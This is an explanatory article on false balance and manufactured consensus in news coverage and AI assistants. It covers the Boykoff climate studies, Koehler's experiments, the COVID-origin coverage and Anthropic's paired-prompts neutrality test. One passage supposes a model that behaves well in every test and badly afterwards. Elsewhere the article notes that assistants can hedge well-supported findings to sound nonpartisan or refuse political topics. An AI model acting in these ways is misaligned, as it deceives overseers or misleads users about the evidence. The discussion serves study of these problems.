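# False balance and manufactured consensus in AI accounts of contested questions

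## What are false balance and manufactured consensus?

False balance and manufactured consensus are opposite errors in describing a disagreement. False balance means presenting positions as about equally credible when the evidence or qualified opinion strongly favours one of them. Manufactured consensus means presenting a question as settled, or giving only one position, when qualified people still disagree about it. Critics of journalism have argued about false balance for decades, mostly over coverage of climate change and vaccines. Both errors now also matter for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people consult on all kinds of disputed questions.

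The word "manufactured" suggests a plot, but the term implies no intent. (Writers on disinformation also use "manufactured consensus" for coordinated accounts that fake public agreement online, which is not the sense here.)

Both errors give the reader a wrong impression of the spread of opinion, meaning how qualified people divide among the positions on a question. False balance makes opinion or evidence look more evenly divided than it is, while manufactured consensus makes a real division look lopsided or absent. An assistant can make either error even if every sentence it writes is true, so checking its facts one at a time will often miss both.

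### A worked example

Suppose that 100 qualified people have considered a yes-or-no question, and 95 of them say yes. Asked the same question, an assistant writes a paragraph on the case for yes and a paragraph of the same length on the case for no, then remarks that the debate continues. A reader with no other information would guess that the experts split about 50 to 50, overestimating the number of dissenters tenfold.

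Now suppose 55 of 100 researchers answer yes to a question and 45 answer no. The assistant explains the case for yes, adds that a few researchers have raised objections, and firmly concludes that the answer is yes. The reader guesses that the split is something like 95 to 5, which leaves out about 40 of the 45 who said no.

The two errors are about the same size, 45 and 40 percentage points, but they do different damage. In the 95-to-5 case, the reader can't tell which way the experts lean. In the 55-to-45 case, the reader learns the majority's answer, and the assistant would pass a test that checked only whether it picked the majority's side. But the reader doesn't learn that nearly half of the experts disagree, which is the main reason to keep looking into the question.

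Two equal paragraphs are roughly accurate when opinion is split 55 to 45, while a firm answer with a brief mention of dissent suits a 95-to-5 split. Neither format suits every question, so a rule such as "always give both sides" prevents manufactured consensus but causes false balance, and "always report the consensus" does the reverse.

Most real cases are less tidy than the example. Somebody has to decide who counts as qualified, and on most questions nobody has taken a poll. There are also usually more than two positions, so an answer can include some and omit others. *Argument Collapse* (2026) measures this kind of narrowing in language models.

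### How an answer conveys a division without numbers

Hardly any answers state what percentage of people hold each view, so readers infer the split from the writing. The position that comes first tends to look like the default, and equal space suggests equal support. A confident closing sentence can outweigh the careful qualifications before it. Vague attribution may be the most misleading cue. "Some scientists attribute the warming to human activity, while others point to natural cycles" is true as long as at least two scientists hold each view, because "some" can mean 97 in 100 or 3 in 100.

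Omission is harder to spot. Terzian (2025), in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, imagines a newspaper article about two art historians who disagree over who painted an unsigned painting. The reporter presents both views but leaves out that one of the historians relied on a method that the vast majority of art historians consider unreliable. Everything in the article is accurate, but a sensible reader will conclude that the matter is open.

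Terzian's real case is a 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire broadcast, planned as a debate on the question "Is climate change real?" between Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, and a man who denied climate change. Read refused to appear, but the station found a replacement and went ahead. Terzian puts agreement among scientists at 97% at the time and cites a later estimate of 99.9%. A listener might reason that both guests are presumably credible, since a reputable broadcaster invited them. The listener might then conclude that if credible people disagree, the evidence presumably does not decide the matter, and it is best to suspend judgment. Terzian argues that this reasoning may be quite rational for someone who cannot assess the science directly. The broadcast supplies misleading higher-order evidence (evidence about the state of the evidence), and the listener may have no other. Terzian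 therefore lays most of the blame on the broadcaster.

Sharon Dunwoody, a scholar of science journalism, writes in Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting* that reporters who balance a story mean that the truth lies somewhere among the views presented. Readers, however, take such stories to mean that "no one knows what's true". She proposes that reporters keep the competing views but also say where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies, in what is called a weight-of-evidence statement.

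Terzian's argument also applies to manufactured consensus. If a source that seems well informed mentions no dissent, a reader can reasonably infer that there is none worth mentioning. An assistant's writing style may strengthen this inference. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that an encyclopedic tone and frequent references to "studies" lead users to take a model's advice as the scientific consensus. This is plausible, but the research it draws on concerns how neutral people think AI systems and algorithms are in general, and does not isolate the effect of tone.

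Human experts have long produced the same impression on purpose. John Beatty, in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2012), studied a group of scientists who had to set the maximum acceptable dose of radiation, and asked why such groups publicly endorse a position as "jointly accepted" when their members disagree. A passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement* gives two possible motives: the members may believe the public is better off hearing one voice, and they may want to protect their standing as experts. The practice can cause harm. Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* recounts the American swine flu campaign of 1976, in which 40 million people received a vaccine against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine was later associated with a higher risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. An inquiry concluded that the scientists had been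 overconfident and that the committee had suppressed dissent for the sake of consensus. An assistant that has only a committee's final report cannot recover disagreement that the committee left out.

### Expert opinion, evidence and values

So far "95 to 5" has stood for a count of experts, not the strength of the evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, asks its authors to rate evidence and agreement separately. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a grid with evidence (limited, medium or robust) on one side and agreement (low, medium or high) on the other. All nine combinations are possible. Experts can agree when there is very little evidence, perhaps because they share an untested assumption, and they can disagree even when there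 is a lot of good data.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view once someone has expressed it and then become overconfident in it. They suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion. If members skip this, 95 votes may represent far fewer than 95 independent judgments. Another rule, relevant to false balance, lets authors use "about as likely as not" for a probability between 33% and 66%, but never to express a lack of knowledge. When an assistant writes "it could go either way", readers can't tell whether the evidence is evenly divided or there is hardly any. Where the evidence is overwhelming, Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state a finding as fact, without hedging.

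Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, argues that scientists who lack a consensus should not report only the majority's view, since this can hide conflicting lines of evidence. Even if the count is accurate, a reader who learns that 55% of experts say yes still doesn't know what evidence troubles the other 45%.

Disagreement over values is different because no expert majority can settle it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* advises reporters to include as many perspectives as possible when those perspectives are purely matters of opinion, which science cannot show to be true or false.

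One topic can include both settled questions and live disputes. Whether the climate is warming is a settled question, meaning a factual one on which the evidence leaves little disagreement among qualified people. But qualified people still disagree about how fast it is warming now, for reasons the evidence has not yet resolved, so that question is a live dispute.

Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global warming has accelerated significantly*, estimated the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun on global temperature and subtracted them. Tandon (2026), in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that the adjusted warming rate was about 0.2°C per decade from the 1970s until 2015 and has been about 0.35°C per decade since. The acceleration passed statistical tests with more than 98% confidence in each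 of five temperature records. Without the subtraction, it did not reach 95% confidence in any of them.

The result therefore depends heavily on the subtraction. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist who contributes to Carbon Brief, called removing El Niño "more of an art than a science" and doubted that anyone could confidently prefer 0.35°C to the 0.27°C that he and others had estimated. Claudie Beaulieu, whose 2024 study had found no detectable surge, praised the new work but said the acceleration might prove temporary. Michael Mann, of the University of Pennsylvania, saw no evidence of acceleration over the past ten years. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, judged the methods generally sound but noted that the tests ignore uncertainty in the subtraction. He added that failing to detect an acceleration in the raw temperatures does not show that there is none.

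Grant Foster, the study's first author, told Carbon Brief that "we all agree it's higher than before", which seems to conflict with Mann's claim that the rate is roughly constant. Carbon Brief added the comments from Mann and Hausfather three days after publishing the article. The temperature record did not change in those three days, but a reader of the later version would have seen a wider disagreement.

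None of these scientists doubts that the planet is warming. An assistant that cited their disagreement as a reason to hedge about warming would create false balance. If it then gave 0.35°C per decade as the established rate, on the grounds that climate science is settled, it would also manufacture consensus.

Whether to tax carbon is partly a factual question, since economists can study how far a given tax cuts emissions. It also depends on how people weigh the living standards of today's households against those of people not yet born, and expertise in economics gives no special authority on that. An AI can reasonably aim to be even-handed here, which means treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Giving equal treatment to the claim that the planet is not warming would be false balance.

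### How developers make an assistant

An assistant begins as a language model. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large amount of text, and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. What the model learns about a dispute at this stage depends on how much people have written on each side. The share of writing for a position may be very different from the share of qualified people who hold it, since a position that only five in a hundred of them support can still fill many web pages.

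Developers then train the model to behave as an assistant. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Many developers also write down principles, for instance that the assistant should not volunteer opinions on divisive political questions, and have a grader, which can be a person or a model, score answers against them. A grader can judge whether an answer sounds fair without knowing how experts divide on the question, so the scores may not reflect how accurately the answer describes that division. A neutrality-trained assistant is one trained or instructed by its developers not to take sides on controversial questions.

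Two further influences come after training. The company that deploys the assistant usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model processes before the user's first message. Some assistants also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents for the model to read before it answers, so the answer depends partly on which documents the search returns.

### Alignment research and cruxes

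Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that reliably do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they don't. People in the field often try to find the crux of a disagreement, a question whose answer would change what a person believes or does about a larger dispute. Suppose someone opposes a carbon tax only because she expects factories to move abroad. Whether factories would move is a crux for her, but not for her neighbour, who opposes all new taxes on principle.

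An alignment researcher might have to choose between testing how models behave and studying their internal workings. Her crux could be whether a model might behave well in every test and badly afterwards. If she became convinced that good tests would expose such a model, she would work on tests. Otherwise, she would study the internals. For now, she can safely ignore the many live disputes in her field that would not change her choice. A settled question should not delay her decision, but it easily could if an AI gave her a falsely balanced answer to it.

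## What did research on news reporting find?

Reporters had to describe disputes they could not judge themselves long before language models did, and researchers have studied the results for decades. They have mostly studied false balance, counting how often it appears in newspapers and running experiments to see what readers take from it. Manufactured consensus is harder to count because an article shows no trace of a dispute the reporter left out. The evidence on it comes mainly from a theory of how journalists sort opinions and from individual mistakes.

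### Why reporters balance

Journalists adopted objectivity as a professional norm as they set themselves apart from an openly partisan press. The norm requires reporters to keep their own opinions out of a story, and they usually show that they have done so by balancing opposing views. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, quote the political scientist Robert Entman as writing that reporters must present "legitimate spokespersons of the conflicting sides" and give both sides roughly equal attention. The sociologist Herbert Gans observed that reporters usually pick the dominant, most widespread or most vocal positions. A vocal position may have hardly any qualified supporters.

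Balance also saves work. Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters called it "a surrogate for validity checks", since a typical journalist has neither the time nor the expertise to check whether a scientific claim is true. Finding someone who disagrees is much quicker. Balance protects reporters from accusations of bias, too. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman argued in 1972 that objectivity works as a "strategic ritual", because reporters can answer such accusations by showing that they quoted both sides. Editors, codes of ethics and the business interests of newspapers reinforce the habit.

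The norm of balance works reasonably well in politics. Ross Gelbspan, whom Boykoff and Boykoff also quote, considered equal treatment a fundamental check on bias when the issue is political or social. He thought the problem was applying it to scientific claims that don't have equal support. *A dangerous balancing act*, a commentary on science coverage, describes false balance as a bias that comes from a sincere effort to avoid bias. Even when both sides deserve a hearing, equal space may not treat them equally. Boykoff and Boykoff note that new and complex ideas take longer to explain, so equal time favours familiar ones.

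### How often newspapers did it

Maxwell and Jules Boykoff searched four American newspapers (the *Wall Street Journal*, *Washington Post*, *New York Times* and *Los Angeles Times*) for news stories from 1988 to 2002 that contained the words "global warming". They left out editorials, letters and reviews. They found 3,543 stories and read every sixth one, 636 in all. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans contribute to global warming, and the Boykoffs sorted those into four categories.

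| How the reporter handled the human contribution to warming | Share of 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to both views | 52.65% |
| Gave both views but emphasised that humans contribute | 35.29% |
| Gave both views but emphasised doubt | 6.18% |
| Gave only the view that humans contribute | 5.88% |

They judged that articles which gave both views but emphasised the human contribution came closest to what scientists thought. By that standard, more than half of the coverage was falsely balanced. In a typical example, a 1992 *Los Angeles Times* story reported that "some scientists" believed carbon dioxide was dangerously heating the planet, but "skeptics" saw no evidence of anything beyond natural variability.

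In 1988 and 1989, most stories emphasised the human contribution. Balanced stories became dominant in 1990 and remained common through 2002, even though the IPCC grew more confident during that time, so the science cannot explain the change. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute it to the issue becoming more political and to a small group of sceptical spokespeople who had learned how to get into the news. Around 1990, government officials also overtook scientists as the most cited sources.

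Some people set out to exploit the norm of quoting both sides by supplying the opposing side themselves. In a draft plan leaked in 1998, industry opponents of climate action proposed recruiting sympathetic scientists and training them in public relations, with a media budget of $600,000. They proposed to measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

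One weakness of the study is that it holds the whole period to roughly one standard. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, allowed that the warming observed so far could be largely natural, and the IPCC didn't announce a "discernible" human influence until its next assessment, about five years later. Some of the earliest balanced stories may therefore have been less misleading than the later ones.

The other problem concerns policy. Of 367 articles that discussed what to do about warming, the Boykoffs classed 78.20% as balanced between cautious, voluntary steps and urgent, mandatory ones. They treated this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate and mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts their finding about the science but objects that they confused scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The objection seems right,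 because a choice between voluntary and mandatory measures depends partly on values, and a reporter who gives both sides equal attention may be doing the job well.

Maxwell Boykoff's *Flogging a dead norm* (2007) extended the count to 2003–2006 and added British newspapers. American coverage still diverged significantly from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004, but the divergence declined over the next two years. Boykoff found no major divergence in British coverage.

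The largest recount is by McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*. They randomly sampled 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. After they removed articles unrelated to the causes of climate change, 2,662 remained. Of these, 2,397 (90%) conveyed that humans are the main cause, 150 (about 6%) balanced the human contribution against natural causes, and 113 (about 4%) denied or played down the human role. Two coders read each article independently and agreed on about 90% of them.

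The 53% and 6% figures aren't directly comparable. McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials, which the earlier study had excluded. They also counted articles as accurate when the writer took human-caused warming for granted, as in a 2009 *New York Times* story about a senator's plans for an emissions bill. Even so, the fall from 53% to 6% is probably too large to be a product of the coding, and the share of accurate articles also rose within the newer study, from about 87% to 92% on the fitted trend.

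Accuracy was below average in some years and at some newspapers. It fell to 82% in 2010, after hackers released emails by climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and peaked at 96% in 2015. At Canada's *National Post*, only 71% of articles were accurate, compared with 97% at the *Toronto Star*. Most of the *Post*'s inaccurate articles played down the human role (20% of its coverage) rather than giving it equal weight with natural causes (9%).

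McAllister and colleagues conclude that people should stop saying that newspapers generally give "both sides" of climate science equal credence. Yet Google Scholar listed 808 citations of the 2004 paper since 2016, and people who cite it often present it as evidence of a current problem. An assistant that learned from this literature could easily repeat a finding about 1988–2002 as a description of newspapers today.

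Coverage of one topic has improved, but reporters haven't necessarily given up false balance. McAllister and colleagues cite a study by Wetts (2020), who compared press releases with coverage in three American newspapers and found that releases opposing climate action got about twice as much coverage as those calling for it. In medicine, *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a recent review, argues that reporters repeated the mistake in September 2025, when they presented the US President's warnings about the painkiller and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. This is the reviewers' interpretation of the coverage, not a count like the Boykoffs'.

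### What balanced reports do to readers

Finding out what people believed after reading the news takes methods other than counting articles. A well-known case is the British controversy over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, which the doctor Andrew Wakefield had linked to autism. Researchers at Cardiff University surveyed the public in 2002, when the coverage was at its height. Dobson reports in *Media misled the public over the MMR vaccine, study says* that fewer than one in four people knew that the bulk of the evidence favoured the vaccine. The share who thought the research was equally divided rose from 39% in April to 53% in October, according to The Open University, although almost all scientific experts rejected the link.

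A survey can't prove that balanced reports caused the belief, since other things also happened between April and October. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to reports. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, gave 327 people one of four news articles: claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only claims against it, only claims for it, or something unrelated. Those who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to believe that experts were divided. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) used the same kind of comparison with 320 undergraduates to examine how safe they thought vaccines were and whether they intended to vaccinate.

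These participants had only the article to go on. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether telling people how experts divide would solve the problem. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion* (2016), he showed every participant a table with a complete count of the experts on each side. The experts were film critics judging a movie in some experiments and economists judging a claim about policy in others. One group saw only the table. Another also read two real comments, one from an expert on each side, and Koehler told them exactly how he had chosen the comments.

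Participants were asked to judge how far the experts agreed. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement overall, and they distinguished less clearly between issues on which experts largely agreed and issues on which they were split. On the high-consensus issues, they were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments should have made no difference to how much agreement people perceived. If 40 critics liked a film and two disliked it, reading one review of each kind does not change those numbers.

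Two opposing comments made readers worse at telling a lopsided split from an even one, even though they had the answer in a table in front of them. This matters more here than the general drop, because someone trying to learn which questions are still open needs to be able to tell the two apart.

Koehler designed the experiments to test whether the effect exists, and he only suggests possible explanations for it. One is that people are poor at discounting an example they know to be unrepresentative. In an older experiment he cites, participants who watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard drew conclusions about prison guards in general, even though they knew the guard was unusually cruel. Two opposing comments may also encourage people to divide opinion into two camps and drift towards an even split. Or the conflict itself may make people feel unsure, and that feeling may spread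 to their other judgments about the issue. Finally, the two comments may dilute the information in the table even if they seem to cancel each other out.

The effect doesn't always appear. Koehler describes an experiment by Corbett and Durfee (2004) in which a dissenting expert's comment did not reliably change how certain the science seemed, but mentioning studies with opposite results did. Jensen and Hurley (2012) gave people pairs of conflicting articles, which raised perceived uncertainty on one issue and lowered it on another.

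A single source can also create false balance by making a settled question look open, even if it quotes nobody who disputes the answer. In November 2025, KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had changed its website to claim, falsely, that nobody can rule out a link between vaccines and autism. European researchers then showed more than 2,900 American adults either the new wording or the agency's older statement that no evidence supports a link. People who read the new wording saw side effects as a greater risk and felt more uncertain, according to Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation*.

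Such an impression can affect what people do. David Rapp, a psychologist at Northwestern who has studied balanced climate reports, told Northwestern University (2022) that some readers will choose the more comforting side, so if someone argues that climate change is nothing to worry about, they won't worry. He adds that people tend to believe whatever they can easily recall, so a claim can seem more credible just because they have come across it before.

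### How much a weight-of-evidence statement repairs

Some large broadcasters support Dunwoody's proposal that reporters add weight-of-evidence statements. Koehler quotes guidance from the BBC and NPR, the American public radio network, that asks for something similar. Whether these statements work depends on what they are compared with.

Megan Imundo and David Rapp tested whether a statement emphasising the broad consensus among experts changes how people respond to balanced reports about climate change. Participants who read the statement gave less weight to climate change deniers than those who didn't, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*. Koehler found that a count of expert opinion informed people less well when two opposing comments accompanied it than when it appeared alone. Together, these results suggest that stating the consensus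 reduces the misleading effect of balanced reporting but doesn't eliminate it.

The MMR survey is consistent with this. Some BBC reports did tell viewers that a vast array of medical experts considered the vaccine safe and that a minority supported Wakefield, but the belief that experts were evenly divided still grew. Many people presumably never saw those reports, so the survey is weak evidence about the effect of such statements.

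In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested other ways of conveying the weight of evidence. Their 887 participants, nearly all students at German universities, read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine against it. They then watched a mock television discussion in which at least one guest attacked the vaccine. Before and after the discussion, they stated how likely they were to get vaccinated. Some versions had three advocates of the vaccine and three deniers, while others had five advocates and one denier. An advocate either answered the denier or said nothing. In two of the three experiments, some participants first read a short explanation of false balance.

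The discussion lowered people's intention to get vaccinated in every experiment. The table shows how much each strategy changed that drop, measured by partial eta squared. This is roughly the share of the variation in people's responses that a strategy accounts for after other influences are set aside, so 0.037 means about 4%.

| Strategy | Experiment 1 (101 people) | Experiment 2 (390 people) | Experiment 3 (396 people) |
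|---|---|---|---|
| An advocate answers the denier | 0.036 (not significant) | 0.078 | 0.129 |
| Warning about false balance | not tested | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Five advocates to one denier | 0.002 (not significant) | below 0.001 (not significant) | 0.006 (not significant) |

Outnumbering the denier had almost no effect, even in the third experiment, where all the guests spoke. Inattention can't be the main reason, because at least 80% of participants in the two larger experiments correctly recalled how many advocates had taken part. Apparently people noticed the five-to-one majority but gave it little weight. The warning helped slightly, although in the third experiment it had no significant effect on general attitudes to the vaccine. Answering the denier's arguments helped more than either the majority or the warning.

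The warning explained false balance in general terms, without telling participants whether the coming discussion suffered from it or what the evidence showed. Schmid and colleagues think this may explain why the effect was small. They did not test whether such a warning might also lead people to dismiss dissent that deserves a hearing, since they used only a case in which the weight of evidence was clear. On a question still in dispute, dismissing such dissent would push people towards a false consensus.

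### Hallin's three spheres

In *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a study of how American journalists covered Vietnam, the media scholar Daniel Hallin offered a framework that applies to both errors. He divided the political world, as journalists treat it, into three spheres. The sphere of consensus contains views they assume everyone shares, so they see no need to present an opposing side. The sphere of legitimate controversy contains questions on which they think reasonable people disagree, and the rules of objectivity and balance fully apply only there. The sphere of deviance contains views they consider unworthy of a hearing, which they ignore, mock or expose.

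A reporter has to decide which sphere a question belongs in before any rule about fairness applies. If he puts a claim that the evidence has refuted into the sphere of legitimate controversy, he will treat it with scrupulous fairness and produce false balance. He manufactures consensus if he puts one side of an unresolved dispute into the sphere of consensus and the other into the sphere of deviance. He can make either mistake while following his professional rules perfectly.

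In Hallin's history of the war, journalists judged what was controversial by the range of respectable opinion in Washington, and television coverage grew more critical largely as politicians and officials began to disagree. The shift in climate coverage around 1990 looks similar, since reporters began to balance the science once politicians had begun to contest it. Following elite opinion in this way leads to false balance when elites argue about something that scientists don't, and to manufactured consensus when elites agree on a question that divides scientists.

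The spheres describe how journalists behave, but they are too coarse to use as a guide to how journalists should behave. A question on which opinion is split 80 to 20 fits none of them well, because the minority is too large to leave out but equal treatment would exaggerate its size.

### The origin of COVID-19

Early coverage of the origin of COVID-19 is a well-documented case of journalists treating a question as settled too soon. In February 2020, Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, suggested that the virus might have come from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors first reported it. The *Washington Post* called this a "conspiracy theory" that was already "debunked" in a headline. Two days later, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, condemning conspiracy theories that the virus did not have a natural origin. In March, five scientists wrote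 in *Nature Medicine* that they did not consider any laboratory-based scenario plausible.

A reporter at the time had some reason to trust this, since Cotton was a politician with an obvious quarrel with China and the relevant experts seemed to agree. But several claims had been conflated. One was that somebody had engineered the virus as a weapon, which had very little support. Another was that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory by accident. Evidence against the first claim did little to rule out the second, and nobody had yet traced the virus to an animal or examined the laboratory well enough to exclude an accident.

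The consensus was also less solid than it appeared. Peter Daszak, who organised the *Lancet* statement, ran an organisation that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, an interest the statement did not disclose. Messages released by a congressional committee in 2023 show that some of the scientists behind the *Nature Medicine* article had taken a laboratory origin seriously in private only weeks before. The scientists say further evidence changed their minds, which may well be true, but a reporter who had only the published article could not have known how recently they had been in doubt.

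In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that an accidental release and a natural spillover from animals both remained viable explanations. Within weeks, the *Washington Post* had removed "debunked" and "conspiracy theory" from its 15-month-old story, explaining that the origin of the virus had not been determined, "then as now". At about the same time, Facebook stopped taking down posts that called the virus man-made.

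The *Post* used the words "then as now" to admit that the question had been open all along. It did not say that Cotton had been right, and it had no proof of a laboratory origin. The question was still open in 2025. The CIA said in January of that year, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. In June, a World Health Organization advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but that a laboratory accident could not be ruled out without information that China had not provided. A journalist who responded to the earlier mistake by presenting the two explanations as equally supported would be replacing manufactured consensus with false balance, unless he could show that the evidence really was even.

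### From newspapers to assistants

Some of reporters' reasons for balance also apply to AI assistants. Like newspapers, the companies that make assistants want to avoid charges of bias. Graders, like reporters, can fall back on whether an account sounds fair, which matters for how developers train assistants to be neutral. Lack of time is less of an excuse for an assistant not to find out what the evidence supports, because it can read dozens of papers in the time a reporter takes to make a phone call.

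The effects on readers may also carry over to AI accounts, since in most of these experiments people just read a short text. However, none of the experiments used an AI assistant, which people may trust more or less than a newspaper.

AI assistants differ more clearly from newspapers in scale. A Canadian who read both the *National Post* and the *Toronto Star* would have noticed that they described climate science differently. One assistant answers millions of people, and if its answers to a question tend to err in the same direction, those people will all get the same wrong impression, with no competing account beside it. Errors are also harder to correct. The *Washington Post* could amend its story where later readers would find it. An assistant's developer can improve its future answers, but a person who read an old one will usually never hear about the change.

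Unlike a newspaper reader, however, someone using an assistant can immediately ask how many scientists hold each view. This probably helps more with false balance than with manufactured consensus, because an answer that leaves a question open prompts the user to ask which side most experts favour, while someone who reads that a theory is "debunked" has little reason to ask who still believes it. Even if the user gets an accurate count, Koehler's experiments suggest that two evenly matched paragraphs earlier in the conversation may still make it harder to judge how far experts agree.

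## How are assistants trained and tested for neutrality, and what do the tests reward?

The developers of AI assistants write rules for balance, train models to follow them, and run automated tests to check whether the training worked. Several of these rules call for balance only where opinion is really divided, but the best-documented public test has no such condition. A model scores well on it by responding equally well to two opposing requests, and the grader compares the two answers with each other, not with the evidence.

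### The written rules

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its rules for political topics in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, engage respectfully with a range of views, and make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks. It should be accurate on every topic and try to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

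That last condition would prevent a lot of false balance if Claude applied it perfectly. It calls for several perspectives on a carbon tax, but gives Claude no reason to add an opposing view on whether people are warming the planet. However, the rule works only if Claude knows whether there is a consensus. If Claude mistakes an open question for a settled one, it can follow the rule exactly and still manufacture consensus, much as Hallin's reporters could by putting a question in the wrong sphere.

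Anthropic includes these rules in Claude's system prompt and also trains Claude towards them. Its "character training" rewards responses that better match a set of traits written in the first person. One trait is to avoid strong partisan stances on issues that Claude believes are complex and open to reasonable disagreement, which again limits neutrality to open questions. Another is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, with no exception for established facts. This usually doesn't harm accuracy, but when supporters of one party reject a well-supported finding, stating it plainly can sound partisan, and a model can sound less partisan by stating it less firmly. Anthropic calls the traits experimental and doesn't report the effect of each one. Companies that build their own products on Claude don't have to follow any of these rules.

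In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes its published rules, the Model Spec, as its formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025) ranks every instruction by authority. Nobody can override the rules at the top. Users can override the defaults lower down by asking explicitly, and the model can drop the guidelines below those if the context suggests it should. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists an earlier version's rules and places "Assume an objective point of view" among the defaults that a user can override.

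OpenAI's models are meant to be objective by default. A user can still get a one-sided essay by asking for one, and will know that it is one-sided. A company that builds on the models can also instruct them to argue for a cause, and OpenAI acknowledges that people using the product may not know about such instructions. Two assistants that run on the same model can therefore describe the same dispute very differently.

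### The White House order

In July 2025, the White House issued an order on "ideologically neutral" AI for federal contractors, based on two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't slant responses towards "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

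Much like Anthropic's rule, the first principle requires a model to express uncertainty only where the information is uncertain. The second is harder to apply, because people disagree about what counts as dogma. A developer with a government contract at stake has some reason to avoid any answer an official might object to, even an accurate one. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, noted that Anthropic publicised its neutrality while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

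*AI's Political Architecture* describes an earlier U.S. attempt to enforce balance, the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics said it gave fringe views too much airtime, and many people believe it led broadcasters to avoid controversial topics altogether. An assistant could likewise avoid trouble by refusing to discuss politics, so a neutrality test needs to count refusals.

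### How the paired-prompts test works

Anthropic's Paired Prompts test sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. One might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. The November 2025 version has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics in American politics and nine types of task, which works out at one pair per combination. Some tasks ask for persuasive essays, stories or jokes, while others ask what research supports a position or how good the evidence for it is.

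The model answers each request in a pair separately, and another model, the grader, compares the two answers. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. It chooses whether the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. A language model assigns a probability to each option before it picks one. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair counts as even-handed if the "similarly helpful" option gets a probability above 0.5, so a pair at 0.55 counts as much as a pair at 0.99. The final score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

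The grader also rates every answer for refusal and for "opposing perspectives", or how far the answer acknowledges counterarguments. The opposing perspectives scale runs from 1, a confident argument with no qualifications, to 5, an answer so hedged that its position is hard to find. Anthropic reports the percentage of answers that the grader would probably rate 4 or 5. A higher percentage is not necessarily better, since an answer can get a 5 by being evasive.

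Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores for two newer Claude models.

| Model | When Anthropic reported the score | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | November 2025 | 66% |
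| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 95% |

Most of these models score so close to the maximum that the test hardly distinguishes them. The larger gaps are hard to interpret because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's system prompt included the rules on even-handedness, and Anthropic says system prompts can noticeably change the results. Some of the five-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may come from those instructions.

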